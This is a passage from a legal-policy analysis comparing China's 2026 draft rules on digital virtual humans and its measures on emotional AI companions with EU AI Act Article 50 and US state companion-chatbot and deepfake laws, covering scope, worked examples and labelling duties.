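# China's 2026 draft rules on digital humans compared with EU and US laws on companion chatbots and deepfakes

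## What did China propose in April 2026, and which laws is it compared with?

Digital virtual humans are computer-made figures on a screen that look and behave like people. Some copy a real person's movements and voice in real time, while others run on software alone. In China they sell goods, answer bank customers and perform as pop idols. On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, or CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for the people and companies that make and use them. The rules would require a label on every digital virtual human and require consent to copy a real person's face or voice. They would also forbid digital partners and relatives for minors.

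The European Union and the United States have no general law on digital humans, but they have separate laws on related problems. Some cover companion chatbots, which are AI systems that act as a friend or lover. Others cover deepfakes, which are AI-made images and recordings that could pass for real ones. Others impose transparency duties, which require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. China also has a second set of rules, on emotionally interactive AI, which five agencies issued a week after the draft and which already binds companies. Any comparison therefore has to start by distinguishing these texts and identifying which of them are law.

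### What digital humans do in China

In a shopping livestream, a host promotes goods while viewers watch, chat and buy. An artificial host can work around the clock, costs little to train and can appear in as many copies as the seller likes. Chen Bing (陈兵, 2026), a competition-law scholar at Nankai University, lists these advantages for digital humans in general in the commentary *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*. Regulators set rules for livestreams before they turned to digital humans themselves. Under e-commerce rules of 18 December 2025, a seller who uses an AI-generated presenter must label it and keep reminding viewers what it is. Whoever runs the livestream is responsible for what the presenter does, as a Shenzhen market regulator explained to Jiang (蒋), Zhao (赵) and Wang (王) (2026) in *直播带货新规 深圳市场监管权威解读《直播电商监督管理办法》*.

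Digital humans are also used for customer service in finance and for guiding hospital patients, according to Huanqiu (环球网) in *数字虚拟人治理有了可行性前瞻性方案* (2026). Chen adds government service desks. Huanqiu also names the abuses that preceded the draft rules: celebrity lookalikes, deepfake fraud, the "revival" of dead people at will, and services that lured minors into compulsive use.

On 11 June 2026, while the draft was still pending, a development zone in Beijing gave an AI-powered idol called Yuri a "Digital Artist Card". It was the first in the country, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026). The card admitted Yuri to a trial scheme for commercial performances by digital humans, which shows that the state is not trying to get rid of them.

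Officials also worry about companionship, especially where children are involved. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60 percent had used AI, and more than one in five said they would rather chat with AI alone than talk to human beings. The question concerned AI chat in general, so it doesn't show how many of these children talk to an AI with a face. The April draft would not cover text chatbots.

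### The CAC and the rank of its rules

Several Chinese authorities share responsibility for the internet, and Article 4 of a draft revision of the country's general internet regulation sets out their roles (CAC, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates network security and enforces the rules on online content nationwide, the telecoms ministry controls entry to the market, and the police handle online crime. The CAC is also a party body, because it serves as the office of the Communist Party's central commission for cyberspace.

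The April draft on virtual humans would become a departmental rule, which ranks below statutes and administrative regulations in Chinese law. The National People's Congress and its standing committee pass statutes, which rank highest. The State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations, which rank second. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules to carry out those statutes and regulations.

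No legislature votes on such a rule. For example, the CAC approved its earlier provisions on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-made or AI-altered media, at an office meeting on 3 November 2022. Two ministries agreed, the heads of all three bodies signed the order on 25 November, and the provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, according to the preamble to the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022).

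Departmental rules can be made quickly, but they are legally weak. Under China's Legislation Law, a departmental rule must implement an existing statute or State Council regulation. Without such a basis, the agency may not add to anyone's duties or reduce anyone's rights. The State Council also caps the fines that such rules can set, which helps explain why the draft's fines stop at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

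China has no AI statute for the rules to implement. Jia (贾) and Long (龙) (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, contrast this with the EU and observe that the regulator has to borrow its authority from other laws. For example, the first article of the draft rules on emotional AI that the CAC (2025) published in December cites five statutes, among them the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, and three administrative regulations. Xie (解), Ren (任) and Zhou (周) (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, describe the whole body of Chinese AI regulation as a series of rules for particular uses of AI, starting with recommendation algorithms in 2022, all under general laws on data and network security.

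### The virtual-human draft and where it stands

The full title is Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comment). It has 27 articles in five chapters, according to *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), a report by the state radio channel Voice of China (中国之声). The chapters cover general provisions, rights protection, service standards, supervision and legal liability, and supplementary provisions. The public had until 6 May 2026 to comment.

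CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), by a partner at the law firm Anjie Broad, describes the second and third chapters, which contain most of the draft's substance. The chapter on rights covers a person's name, image and reputation, personal data, intellectual property, and minors. The chapter on standards covers daily operation, including labels, lawful data, risk monitoring, log-keeping and a complaints channel. Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people would also have to register their algorithms with the CAC, a process called algorithm filing.

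Very little of this is new in kind. A note on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, describes the draft as extending existing Chinese rules on synthetic media, personal data and online services to avatars, which seems right. The draft adds a single set of rules organised around digital humans, with duties for everyone involved in them.

The draft defines three roles. A service provider offers the digital human service. A technical supporter supplies the underlying technology, such as an AI model or cloud computing. A service user uses the service to make, copy or publish content. Suppose a shop rents an avatar to present its livestream. The rental firm is the provider, the developer of the AI model behind the avatar is a technical supporter, and the shop is the user because it publishes the stream.

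However, CTILS counts a business that deploys a virtual customer-service agent as a provider, so a shop would seem to change roles when it moves its avatar from livestreaming to customer service. Chinese commentators also tend to count four responsible parties, because they include the platforms that spread the content. Du Cuilan, deputy director of China's national internet emergency centre, does so in Huanqiu's report, and so does Chen.

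Yu Xun, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, told Voice of China that the draft places duties on users because the tools are now so easy that any ordinary person can create and publish a digital human. Previously, responsibility for complicated technology rested with a few large companies. CTILS objects that the duties of the three roles are still too similar, given how much the roles differ in power and size.

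As of early December 2026, the measures are still a proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the draft as "processing consultation" from the day comments closed. Three months later, on 5 August, Chen was still urging the authorities to bring the measures into effect soon. No final version had appeared by late November.

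Eight months have passed without a final text, but the record of earlier drafts gives little reason to conclude that the CAC has dropped the idea. The rules on emotional AI went from draft to final text in about fifteen weeks, but the deep synthesis provisions took ten months. Their draft, translated into English in Creemers (2022), *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, dates from January 2022, and the signed order dates from that November. The CAC also sometimes seeks public comment a second time, as it did in July 2026 after changes to the text of the general internet regulation.

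The April draft's wording may well change too, especially at the edges of its scope. The December 2025 draft of the rules on emotional AI covered services that engage in "emotional interaction" with people, a phrase that Jia and Long thought might need further clarification. The final text covers continuing emotional interaction and expressly excludes customer service, study aids and other tools. These changes took a good part of the industry out of the rules.

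### The measures on emotional AI, and two older sets of rules

Those final rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services (the "interaction measures"). The CAC issued them on 10 April 2026 with the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). They have been in force since 15 July 2026.

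The interaction measures and the virtual-human draft are easy to confuse because they were published a week apart and share some prohibitions. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, another Han Kun commentary, Duan (段), Wang (王) and colleagues (2026) write that the interaction measures deal with how an algorithm relates to people, while the draft deals with whose identity the algorithm adopts and whether users will mistake it for a particular person. A text-only chatbot that plays a boyfriend comes under the interaction measures alone, while an avatar that reads out bank charges would come under the draft alone. Both would apply to a boyfriend chatbot with a face and a voice.

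Duan and colleagues think it makes sense to regulate a digital human's face separately from the relationship users form with it. They argue that a more lifelike form does not always mean a stronger emotional hold. Text and voice leave more to the imagination, so a faceless companion may attract more feeling than an animated one. They associate the avatar with different dangers, namely confusion about identity and the theft of someone's likeness. The argument about emotional hold is plausible, but the same commentary also claims that a realistic face markedly raises the risk of emotional dependence, and Duan and colleagues offer no data for either claim. Their argument about the avatar's dangers better supports separate rules, because a stolen face harms its owner whether or not any user grows attached to it.

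Companies have also had to respond to the interaction measures, whereas the virtual-human draft is not yet binding. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must assess the safety of a service covered by the measures before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. On the day the measures took effect, Xinhua reported that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features, though it did not explain the connection to the measures.

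Both texts build on two earlier sets of rules. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, regulate services that generate or alter text, sound, images and virtual figures. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated or Composed Content, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and marks hidden in the file.

### The laws on the other side

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets transparency duties for chatbots, synthetic media and deepfakes. One of those duties is to mark AI output in a machine-readable form, and a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave the makers of AI generators already on the market more time to comply with it. The Act has no article specifically on AI companions. When Duan and colleagues wrote in April 2026, members of the European Parliament were pressing to have companions listed as "high-risk",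 the class of systems with the heaviest duties.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states have been the first to regulate companion chatbots. New York included its law in the 2025 state budget. California followed that autumn with SB 243, whose duties include responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. Washington and Oregon passed companion laws in 2026. The only federal statute in the comparison, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is much narrower. It targets intimate images, including AI-made ones, published without the consent of the person shown.

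| Law | Made by | Adopted or published | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-human draft | CAC | 3 April 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 6 May 2026 |
| Interaction measures | CAC and four other agencies | 10 April 2026 | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | European Parliament and Council | 13 June 2024; amended 2026 | Applies since 2 August 2026, with extra time for machine-readable marking by generators already on the market |
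| New York companion law | State legislature | May 2025 | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | State legislature | 13 October 2025 (signed) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | State legislature | 2026 | Written to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | State legislature | 2026 | Written to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | US Congress | 19 May 2025 (signed) | Criminal provisions in force since signing; platforms' removal duty since 19 May 2026 |

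In this table, the American state laws on companions are best compared with China's interaction measures, rather than with the virtual-human draft. The interaction measures are binding and address the same worry about attachment. The draft is closest to Article 50 and to the American laws on copied faces and voices. According to Duan and colleagues, all three jurisdictions share one duty, that an AI must disclose that it is not human. In the United States, however, this duty exists only in state laws, since no federal statute imposes it.

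## Which avatars and chatbots does each law cover?

Each law defines the products it covers by a different feature, so a product can fall under most of these laws or only one. A small design change can alter which laws apply.

### Figures that look human

The virtual-human draft's definition, as Voice of China reported it, has five elements:

1. The figure exists in a non-physical world.
2. Its makers use graphics, digital image processing or AI.
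3. A real person or a computer drives it.
4. It simulates human appearance.
5. It has features such as a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact or a personality.

The definition of a digital virtual human lists AI as only one option, so an actor whose movements a motion-capture system maps onto a drawn body counts even if the studio uses only ordinary graphics software. CTILS reads the definition the same way. This scope is odd for a draft that people usually discuss as AI regulation, but it fits the harm, because someone who appears with a stranger's face on a video call can deceive the other person even if no software chooses the words.

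Huang (黄), in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a lawyer's guide for retailers, classifies digital humans as flat or three-dimensional, controlled by a live actor or automatic, lifelike or cartoon, and interactive or one-way. He considers the legal risk highest when a live actor controls a three-dimensional, interactive copy of a real person.

The Chinese text joins the features in the fifth element with "or", so one of them seems to be enough. An avatar that recites a script and can't answer questions would still count. The Chinese verb means that the figure must have such traits, but English summaries are less clear about this requirement. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* says the figures "may have" them, which would also cover a silent portrait with no personality.

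Most exclusions come from the requirement that a digital human look human. A voice assistant without a face falls outside the definition, as does a radio advertisement in a cloned voice. A talking cat probably does too, although the definition doesn't specify how human a cartoon has to look. Robots are excluded because they are physical. Duan and colleagues classify them as "embodied" AI, for which China has a separate system of technical standards.

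### Continuing emotional interaction

The interaction measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and way of communicating, and that keep up an emotional interaction with the user. Article 2, in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), lists care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video, so a service can be covered without showing a face. The measures apply only to AI, so they don't cover a human performer who interacts with customers through an avatar, even if the customers become emotionally attached.

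Duan and colleagues regard continuity as the deciding element, so long-term companionship is covered but a single conversation with a customer-service bot is not. The exclusions for customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools apply only if there is no continuing emotional interaction. A homework chatbot that a pupil confides in every evening could therefore lose its exemption.

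The meaning of "emotional interaction" was already in dispute when the CAC published its first draft in December 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2026) observed in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that nearly every public chatbot imitates human traits and that most will respond emotionally if prompted. They doubted that the CAC wanted to burden the whole industry, since the draft's limits on training models with users' conversations would have hurt Chinese companies. They suggested that the CAC could regulate a type of behaviour instead of a type of product.

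They report a proposal of this kind from Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Hong would count a dialogue as emotional interaction if it met at least two of three criteria: the AI is running emotion recognition, the results change what it produces, and it responds in a "structured empathetic style". The same chatbot could then be covered by the rules in one conversation but not in the next, so a company would have to monitor its product constantly to know which rules applied.

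The final measures, though narrower than the draft, contain no such test. Dong and Wang (2026), of Xiamen University, still find the phrase "continuing emotional interaction" highly abstract and vague in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*. They worry that regulators could apply the rules to low-risk services that merely answer questions or complete tasks, which would raise companies' costs and use up regulators' time. The exclusions partly address this worry, but they depend on the same undefined phrase, since a work assistant is exempt if it involves no continuing emotional interaction.

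Dong and Wang would have regulators look for four signs:

- the system has repeated exchanges with the same user;
- it adapts its answers to that user's history or preferences;
- its answers go beyond the task into comfort or companionship;
- its main purpose is something other than getting a task done.

They would add a list of typical services, such as AI pets and simulated relatives, and a longer list of exclusions. This is clearer than the current text, but a service need not show all four signs and they don't specify how many are enough, so regulators would keep a good deal of discretion.

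Their other complaint is that the final text does not define "provider", which the December draft defined as any organisation or individual that uses AI to provide such a service. Many apps run on a model that another company built and rents out, and it is unclear whether that company counts as a provider. Dong and Wang think that Article 11, which sets rules for training data, might apply to it. The virtual-human draft does have a separate term for such companies, "technical supporters".

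### The EU's two tests

Article 50(1) of the AI Act applies to AI systems that are meant to interact directly with people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) break this into four conditions. The system must be an AI system, which rules out a traditional out-of-office reply. It must be meant for a two-way exchange. The exchange must be direct, without a human passing on the machine's output. It must also involve a human at the other end, not just machines.

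These conditions do not depend on emotion or appearance. The Commission's examples include customer-support bots, voice assistants, coding agents, AI companions and robotic pets. Its question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, adds avatars. A bank's customer-service bot, which the interaction measures leave out, is a typical case in the EU. The main exception is for interactions that would be obviously artificial to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

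The second test is for deepfakes. Article 3(60) of the Act defines a "deep fake" as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or altered, that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and that falsely appears authentic or truthful.

The Commission reads "existing" to cover any subject that could plausibly exist. It expressly includes "realistic AI-generated human avatars", so an invented saleswoman who resembles nobody in particular can be a deepfake. The Commission reasons that invented people can deceive an audience too. That is true, but its reading stretches the word "existing" a long way, since the word seems to limit the definition to copies of real people and things. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the definition more narrowly.

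If the Commission's reading holds, the EU's deepfake definition is closer to the Chinese draft than any other Western provision examined here. The two still differ over deception, because the EU definition covers only content that could pass for real. Whether it could depends on the context and on the audience the publisher can foresee. The publisher need not intend to mislead anyone. If children or elderly people are likely to see the content, it may be enough that it would mislead them. A photorealistic image is more likely to qualify, but the Commission doesn't treat realism as decisive. Its examples of excluded content include a video of mice arguing about cheese.

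The Chinese draft has no such requirement. It would cover a cartoon pop idol whose fans all know she is a drawing, while the EU definition normally would not. The EU definition also covers things that are not figures, such as an AI-made picture that makes a product look better than it is.

According to the Commission, people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity don't have to label them under the EU's AI Act, even if they post them on social media. They do have to once they regularly earn money from their deepfakes. The Chinese draft's definition of a service user, as CTILS translates it, has no exception for amateurs.

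### Companions in New York and California

According to Dong and Wang, New York defines an AI companion as a system that remembers the user to personalise its responses, raises emotional matters unprompted, and keeps up a continuing dialogue. They read California's SB 243 as covering systems that can interact with people and sustain a relationship over time. On their account, neither definition requires the system to have a face or a voice.

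The exclusions differ more than the definitions. New York excludes systems that only provide customer service, tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and software that businesses use internally. California excludes bots built for practical functions, video game characters that discuss only the game and avoid high-risk subjects, and voice assistants in consumer devices if they neither sustain a relationship nor provoke emotional responses. China's measures have no exclusion for games, so they could cover a game character that befriends a player over several months.

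New York's exclusion for efficiency tools depends on what the maker designed and advertised, while China's exclusion for work assistants depends on how the assistant and the user interact. Suppose an office worker falls in love with a program sold for writing emails, and the program responds romantically. The company would have a better argument for exemption in New York than in China.

According to Singer and Sheehan, both American laws and China's December draft leave it unclear whether they cover only dedicated companion chatbots or also general-purpose chatbots that people use for company. The answer matters commercially because far more people use general assistants than dedicated companion apps.

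### Where the users are

Both Chinese texts apply to services offered to the public within China. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* says the virtual-human draft covers online information services that organisations or individuals provide to the public in China through digital virtual humans. It is less clear how this applies to companies abroad.

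Latham & Watkins think the interaction measures probably don't cover offshore providers, because the text doesn't mention them, while China's 2023 regulation on generative AI expressly includes them. Jia and Long had read the December draft as possibly covering services supplied from abroad, because it referred to a public inside China and didn't limit where the provider could be. The final text keeps that wording. Jia and Long's reading seems to me at least as good as Latham & Watkins's, but the CAC has left both open.

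The EU's reach is wider and more explicit. A provider that puts an AI system on the EU market must comply wherever it is based. A foreign company that publishes deepfakes must comply if it foresees that people in the EU will see them. The Commission gives posting on the globally accessible internet as an example. The company doesn't have to comply for content that reaches the EU through channels it could neither foresee nor control. The California and New York laws apply when users are in the state, even if the company's office is elsewhere.

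The interaction measures and the virtual-human draft both apply only to services that reach the public. Latham & Watkins therefore considers services for internal use likely to fall outside the interaction measures, and the same is probably true of the draft. For example, the Commission counts a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results as a deepfake, but that avatar would probably fall outside both Chinese texts.

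### Three cases

The table applies the definitions to three products. The first is a photorealistic avatar that sells goods in a livestream while an actor in a motion-capture suit provides its movements and voice. The second is a romantic companion chatbot that communicates only by text. The third is an online video advertisement that uses the cloned face and voice of a dead singer.

| Law | Sales avatar with a live actor | Text-only romantic companion | Advertisement with a dead singer |
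|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-human draft | Yes | Apparently not: no human appearance | Yes: a human figure with a voice |
| Interaction measures | No: a person does the talking | Yes | No: nobody interacts with it |
| EU AI Act, direct interaction | Probably not: viewers deal with a person | Yes | No: no two-way exchange |
| EU AI Act, deepfake | Only if AI makes or alters the figure and it could pass for real | No: text only | Yes, if it could pass for real |
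| New York companion law | No | Yes, if it has the three features | No |
| California SB 243 | No | Yes | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No: no intimate image | No: no image | No, unless the image is intimate |

The Chinese draft is the only text in the table that applies to the sales avatar if the studio uses ordinary graphics software. If AI generates the face, the EU's deepfake definition probably applies too. If software later takes over the conversation from the actor, viewers are interacting directly with an AI system, and Article 50(1) applies for as long as the software is in control. The Commission takes a similar view of services that mix human and machine replies, applying the duty to the machine's part. The Chinese draft treats the avatar as a digital virtual human whether the actor or the software controls it.

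None of the EU or US laws in the table has an equivalent category. Each requires something beyond a human-looking figure: an AI that converses, a recording that could deceive, a lasting relationship or an intimate image. US laws on "digital replicas" cover computer-made copies of an identifiable person's face, voice or performance, so they don't apply to an avatar that resembles no real person.

The dead singer's advertisement seems to fall under both the EU definition of a deepfake and the Chinese draft. Even viewers who know that the singer has died could take the performance for old footage. The Commission names replicas of deceased actors among the uses of AI that are likely to make content falsely appear authentic, and it lists a celebrity's AI-made likeness in an advertisement as a deepfake. Huang includes one-way figures in the Chinese draft's scope, so the advertisement doesn't have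 to respond to viewers to be covered. Duan and colleagues note that the draft has specific rules on the personality interests of the dead. If the advertiser used only the cloned voice, without the picture, the advertisement would seem to fall outside the draft, but the EU definition would still cover it as audio.

Adding a portrait to the text-only companion might bring it under the draft. A still picture of an invented boyfriend simulates human appearance, and the chatbot has a personality and can interact. It is unclear whether the picture and the chatbot together make one "virtual figure". Duan and colleagues advise companies to check whether a product deals with users through a recognisable image and identity, and a companion with a name and a face in the chat window might well do so.

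## Must an avatar be labelled as artificial?

China's virtual-human draft would require every digital virtual human offered to the public to carry a visible label for as long as it is on screen. European and American laws require disclosure in narrower situations, such as a conversation with an AI or a recording that could pass for real, and a notice at the beginning satisfies most of them.

### The words "digital human"

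Article 13 of China's draft requires avatars to be labelled. According to Huang, the part of the screen that displays the figure must show a prominent notice containing the words "digital human" (数字人) continuously from the start of the service. The service provider, the service user and any platform that distributes the content are all responsible for the notice, which must also comply with the national rules on labelling AI-made content.

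English accounts are vaguer. The note on Mondaq says only that the label will "likely" apply throughout the avatar's use. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026), a report for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, mentions only service providers whose figures interact with people. Huang's version is probably more accurate, because Duan and colleagues also write that the notice must be displayed throughout and that users share the provider's duty to disclose.

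If a shop rents an avatar for its livestream, the shop, the rental firm and the platform would all be responsible for the three-character label on the screen. Huang advises retailers to specify in the supply contract who adds it. But the contract doesn't bind the platform or the regulator, so the shop would still have to check its own stream.

Retailers have a commercial reason to keep the notice small. Huang writes that they design avatars to seem as real and trustworthy as possible because customers then buy more, and that this realism also leads customers to mistake the avatar for a person.

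The label "digital human" suits the draft's broad scope because it is true even of a figure that an actor controls without any AI, for which "made by AI" would be false. However, viewers can't tell from the label whether a person or a program is talking to them, which many would want to know, for example when they consult a bank's adviser.

The interaction measures fill this gap for companions. Providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI service and not a natural person (Hong Kong China News Agency [香港中通社], *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026), and must remind users who show signs of dependence. The bank's adviser normally falls outside those measures because they exclude customer service.

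Duan and colleagues expect the notice to make emotional dependence much less likely, because users will know they are talking to a machine. This is doubtful for companion apps, since most people who download an AI girlfriend already know it is an AI.

### The labels Chinese law already requires

Many AI avatars in China already need a label, even without the draft rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since September 2025, require explicit labels that people can see or hear and implicit labels hidden in the file's data.

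The explicit label depends on the medium. A video needs a prominent notice at the start and another around the area where it plays. Notices in the middle or at the end are optional. A virtual scene needs a notice on its opening screen, and the company may choose to keep one displayed afterwards. Audio needs a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal. For digital humans, the draft would require a notice to be displayed continuously.

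A national standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), took effect on the same day as the measures and gives examples of labels, including labels for interactive screens. It requires a written label to combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". The rhythmic signal for audio spells "AI" in Morse code.

The labelling measures refer back to the 2022 deep synthesis provisions, which require a visible label on certain services only if the result could confuse or mislead the public. The operator of an obviously drawn pop idol could argue that she needs no label because she confuses nobody. That argument would fail under Article 13 of the draft, as Huang describes it, because the duty to label doesn't depend on confusion.

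The implicit label goes into the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file. It must state that the content is AI-made and give the service provider's name or code and a number for the item. The CAC encourages providers to add a digital watermark, a pattern in the sound or picture that software can detect but people normally can't.

Platforms then have to check what people upload. If the metadata shows that a video is AI-made, the platform must add a notice saying so. If the metadata doesn't show this but the uploader declares it, the platform must warn that the video may be AI-made. If there is no such metadata or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it must label the video as suspected AI content. These three labels give viewers more information than a yes-or-no label, although "suspected" will sometimes appear on real footage.

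Article 9 makes a large exception. A provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it and accepts, in the user agreement, responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months. An advertising agency can therefore obtain a video of an AI saleswoman without a visible label, but must declare and label it when publishing it. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to provide tools for doing so.

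Some industries have further rules. The livestream rules, *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), took effect on 1 February 2026. Zhang (2026), in *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector*, reports that they cover AI hosts for the first time. If the draft becomes law unchanged, an AI host would need the new notice as well as the continuing AI notice required by the livestream rules. One notice could perhaps satisfy both if it contained the words "digital human" and mentioned AI.

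China has no general exemption from labelling for fiction. Since 1 September 2026, AI-made micro-dramas (series of very short episodes for phones) have needed a prominent notice in every episode, according to the Beijing Youth Daily's *微短剧有了统一"身份证"* (2026). The video app Douyin carried about 221,900 new AI dramas and AI-animated comics in the first half of 2026.

### The EU's Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

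Article 50 of the AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. If a system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires the provider to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. For example, the developer of a customer-service avatar must build in the notice rather than leave it to the bank that rents the avatar. Systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime are exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

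Paragraph 2 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, compatible between systems, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, considering the cost and the state of the art. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt, as are tools that don't substantially change the user's input. The requirement therefore covers a program that generates a new presenter, but not one that brightens a presenter's video.

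Paragraph 3 requires deployers to inform people exposed to systems that recognise emotions or sort people into categories from their bodies, faces or voices. This could matter for avatars, since Chen describes digital humans that use "affective computing" to sense what customers need and adjust their replies. The deployer must also give this notice if the avatar reads a customer's face through a webcam, but not if it only infers mood from typed words, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data.

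Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The duty is lighter for a work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose that the work contains AI-made or AI-altered content, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. For example, a film company might put the disclosure in the credits instead of in an on-screen caption.

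The same paragraph covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Deployers don't have to disclose that AI wrote the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Usercentrics, a seller of consent-management software, too broadly describes this as an exemption for AI-assisted "content" that a person reviews before publication. The exemption covers only text, so a television station can't avoid labelling a deepfake presenter by having an editor approve the video.

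Paragraph 5 requires all of these notices to be clear, accessible and given no later than a person's first interaction or exposure. A label at the start of a recorded advertisement would usually satisfy this. Viewers who join a livestream late miss the opening notice, so a careful European seller might well keep the label on screen throughout, as the Chinese draft would require.

Article 50's remaining paragraphs leave other transparency laws in force and provide for codes of practice. The article does not require social networks to label deepfakes that others post. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks, and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure.

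### The code of practice and the deadlines

The European Commission announced the final code on 10 June 2026 in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code offers providers and deployers practical steps for meeting their duties. Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

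In their first draft, in December 2025, the experts asked providers to combine several kinds of mark, including metadata and watermarks, because no single technique was reliable enough. They also proposed a common icon for deepfakes, so that viewers across the EU would learn the same symbol.

The code is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for proving compliance. That seems likely, because Article 50 uses words like "robust" and "effective" without defining them, and a company that rejects the code will have to persuade a regulator that its own method is good enough. China, by contrast, has set much of the detail in a compulsory national standard.

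Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus delayed only the requirement for machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market before that date. Those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 243, the operator of a companion chatbot must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that they were talking to a human. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose the AI even if the chatbot would not mislead. The California test resembles the EU's exception for cases where the AI is obvious, but EU law requires providers to inform people by default.

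New York's companion law requires operators to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human, even if no one would be misled. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not give the opening notice more than once a day. They must also repeat it during long conversations.

Neither companion law would help someone watching an artificial saleswoman. An older California law, the BOT Act, has covered some of these cases since 2019. It forbids people to use an automated online account to mislead someone in California about the account's artificial identity in order to sell goods or influence a vote. A seller who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the law. Because the law requires an intent to deceive, it covers far fewer avatars than the Chinese draft would.

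California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is closer to the hidden-label rules in China and the EU. It applies to companies whose publicly accessible AI generators have more than a million monthly users, but doesn't cover text. These companies must offer a free tool for detecting their own output and an optional visible label for users. They must also put a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio that gives the company's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A later law, AB 853, delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and requires large platforms to show this hidden data to viewers from January 2027.

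New York has a law much closer to Article 13. It was adopted in December 2025, with effect from June 2026, and requires anyone who produces or creates an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know is in it. A synthetic performer is a figure made with generative AI or another software algorithm to give the impression of a human performance, without being recognisable as any real performer.

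This definition covers an invented saleswoman, whom American laws on digital replicas leave out. Like the Chinese draft, it also extends beyond generative AI. But it applies only to advertising, and sound-only advertisements are exempt. Advertisements for films, games and similar works are also exempt if the figure appears in them as it does in the work. Using AI solely to translate a human performer's speech is exempt too.

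### Four differences

| Rule | Wording or content | Duration | Who must label | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual-human draft, Article 13 | Must contain "digital human" | Throughout | Provider, user and distributing platform | None in Huang's or Tang's account |
| China's labelling measures | That the content is AI-made | Video: at the start and around the player; hidden mark in the file | Provider, uploader and platform | Visible label may come later if the user accepts the duty |
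| EU Article 50(1) | That the person is dealing with an AI | By the first interaction | Provider | Obvious cases; some crime-fighting systems |
| EU Article 50(4), deepfakes | That the content is artificial or altered | By the first exposure | Deployer | Lighter duty for art and satire; some crime-fighting uses |
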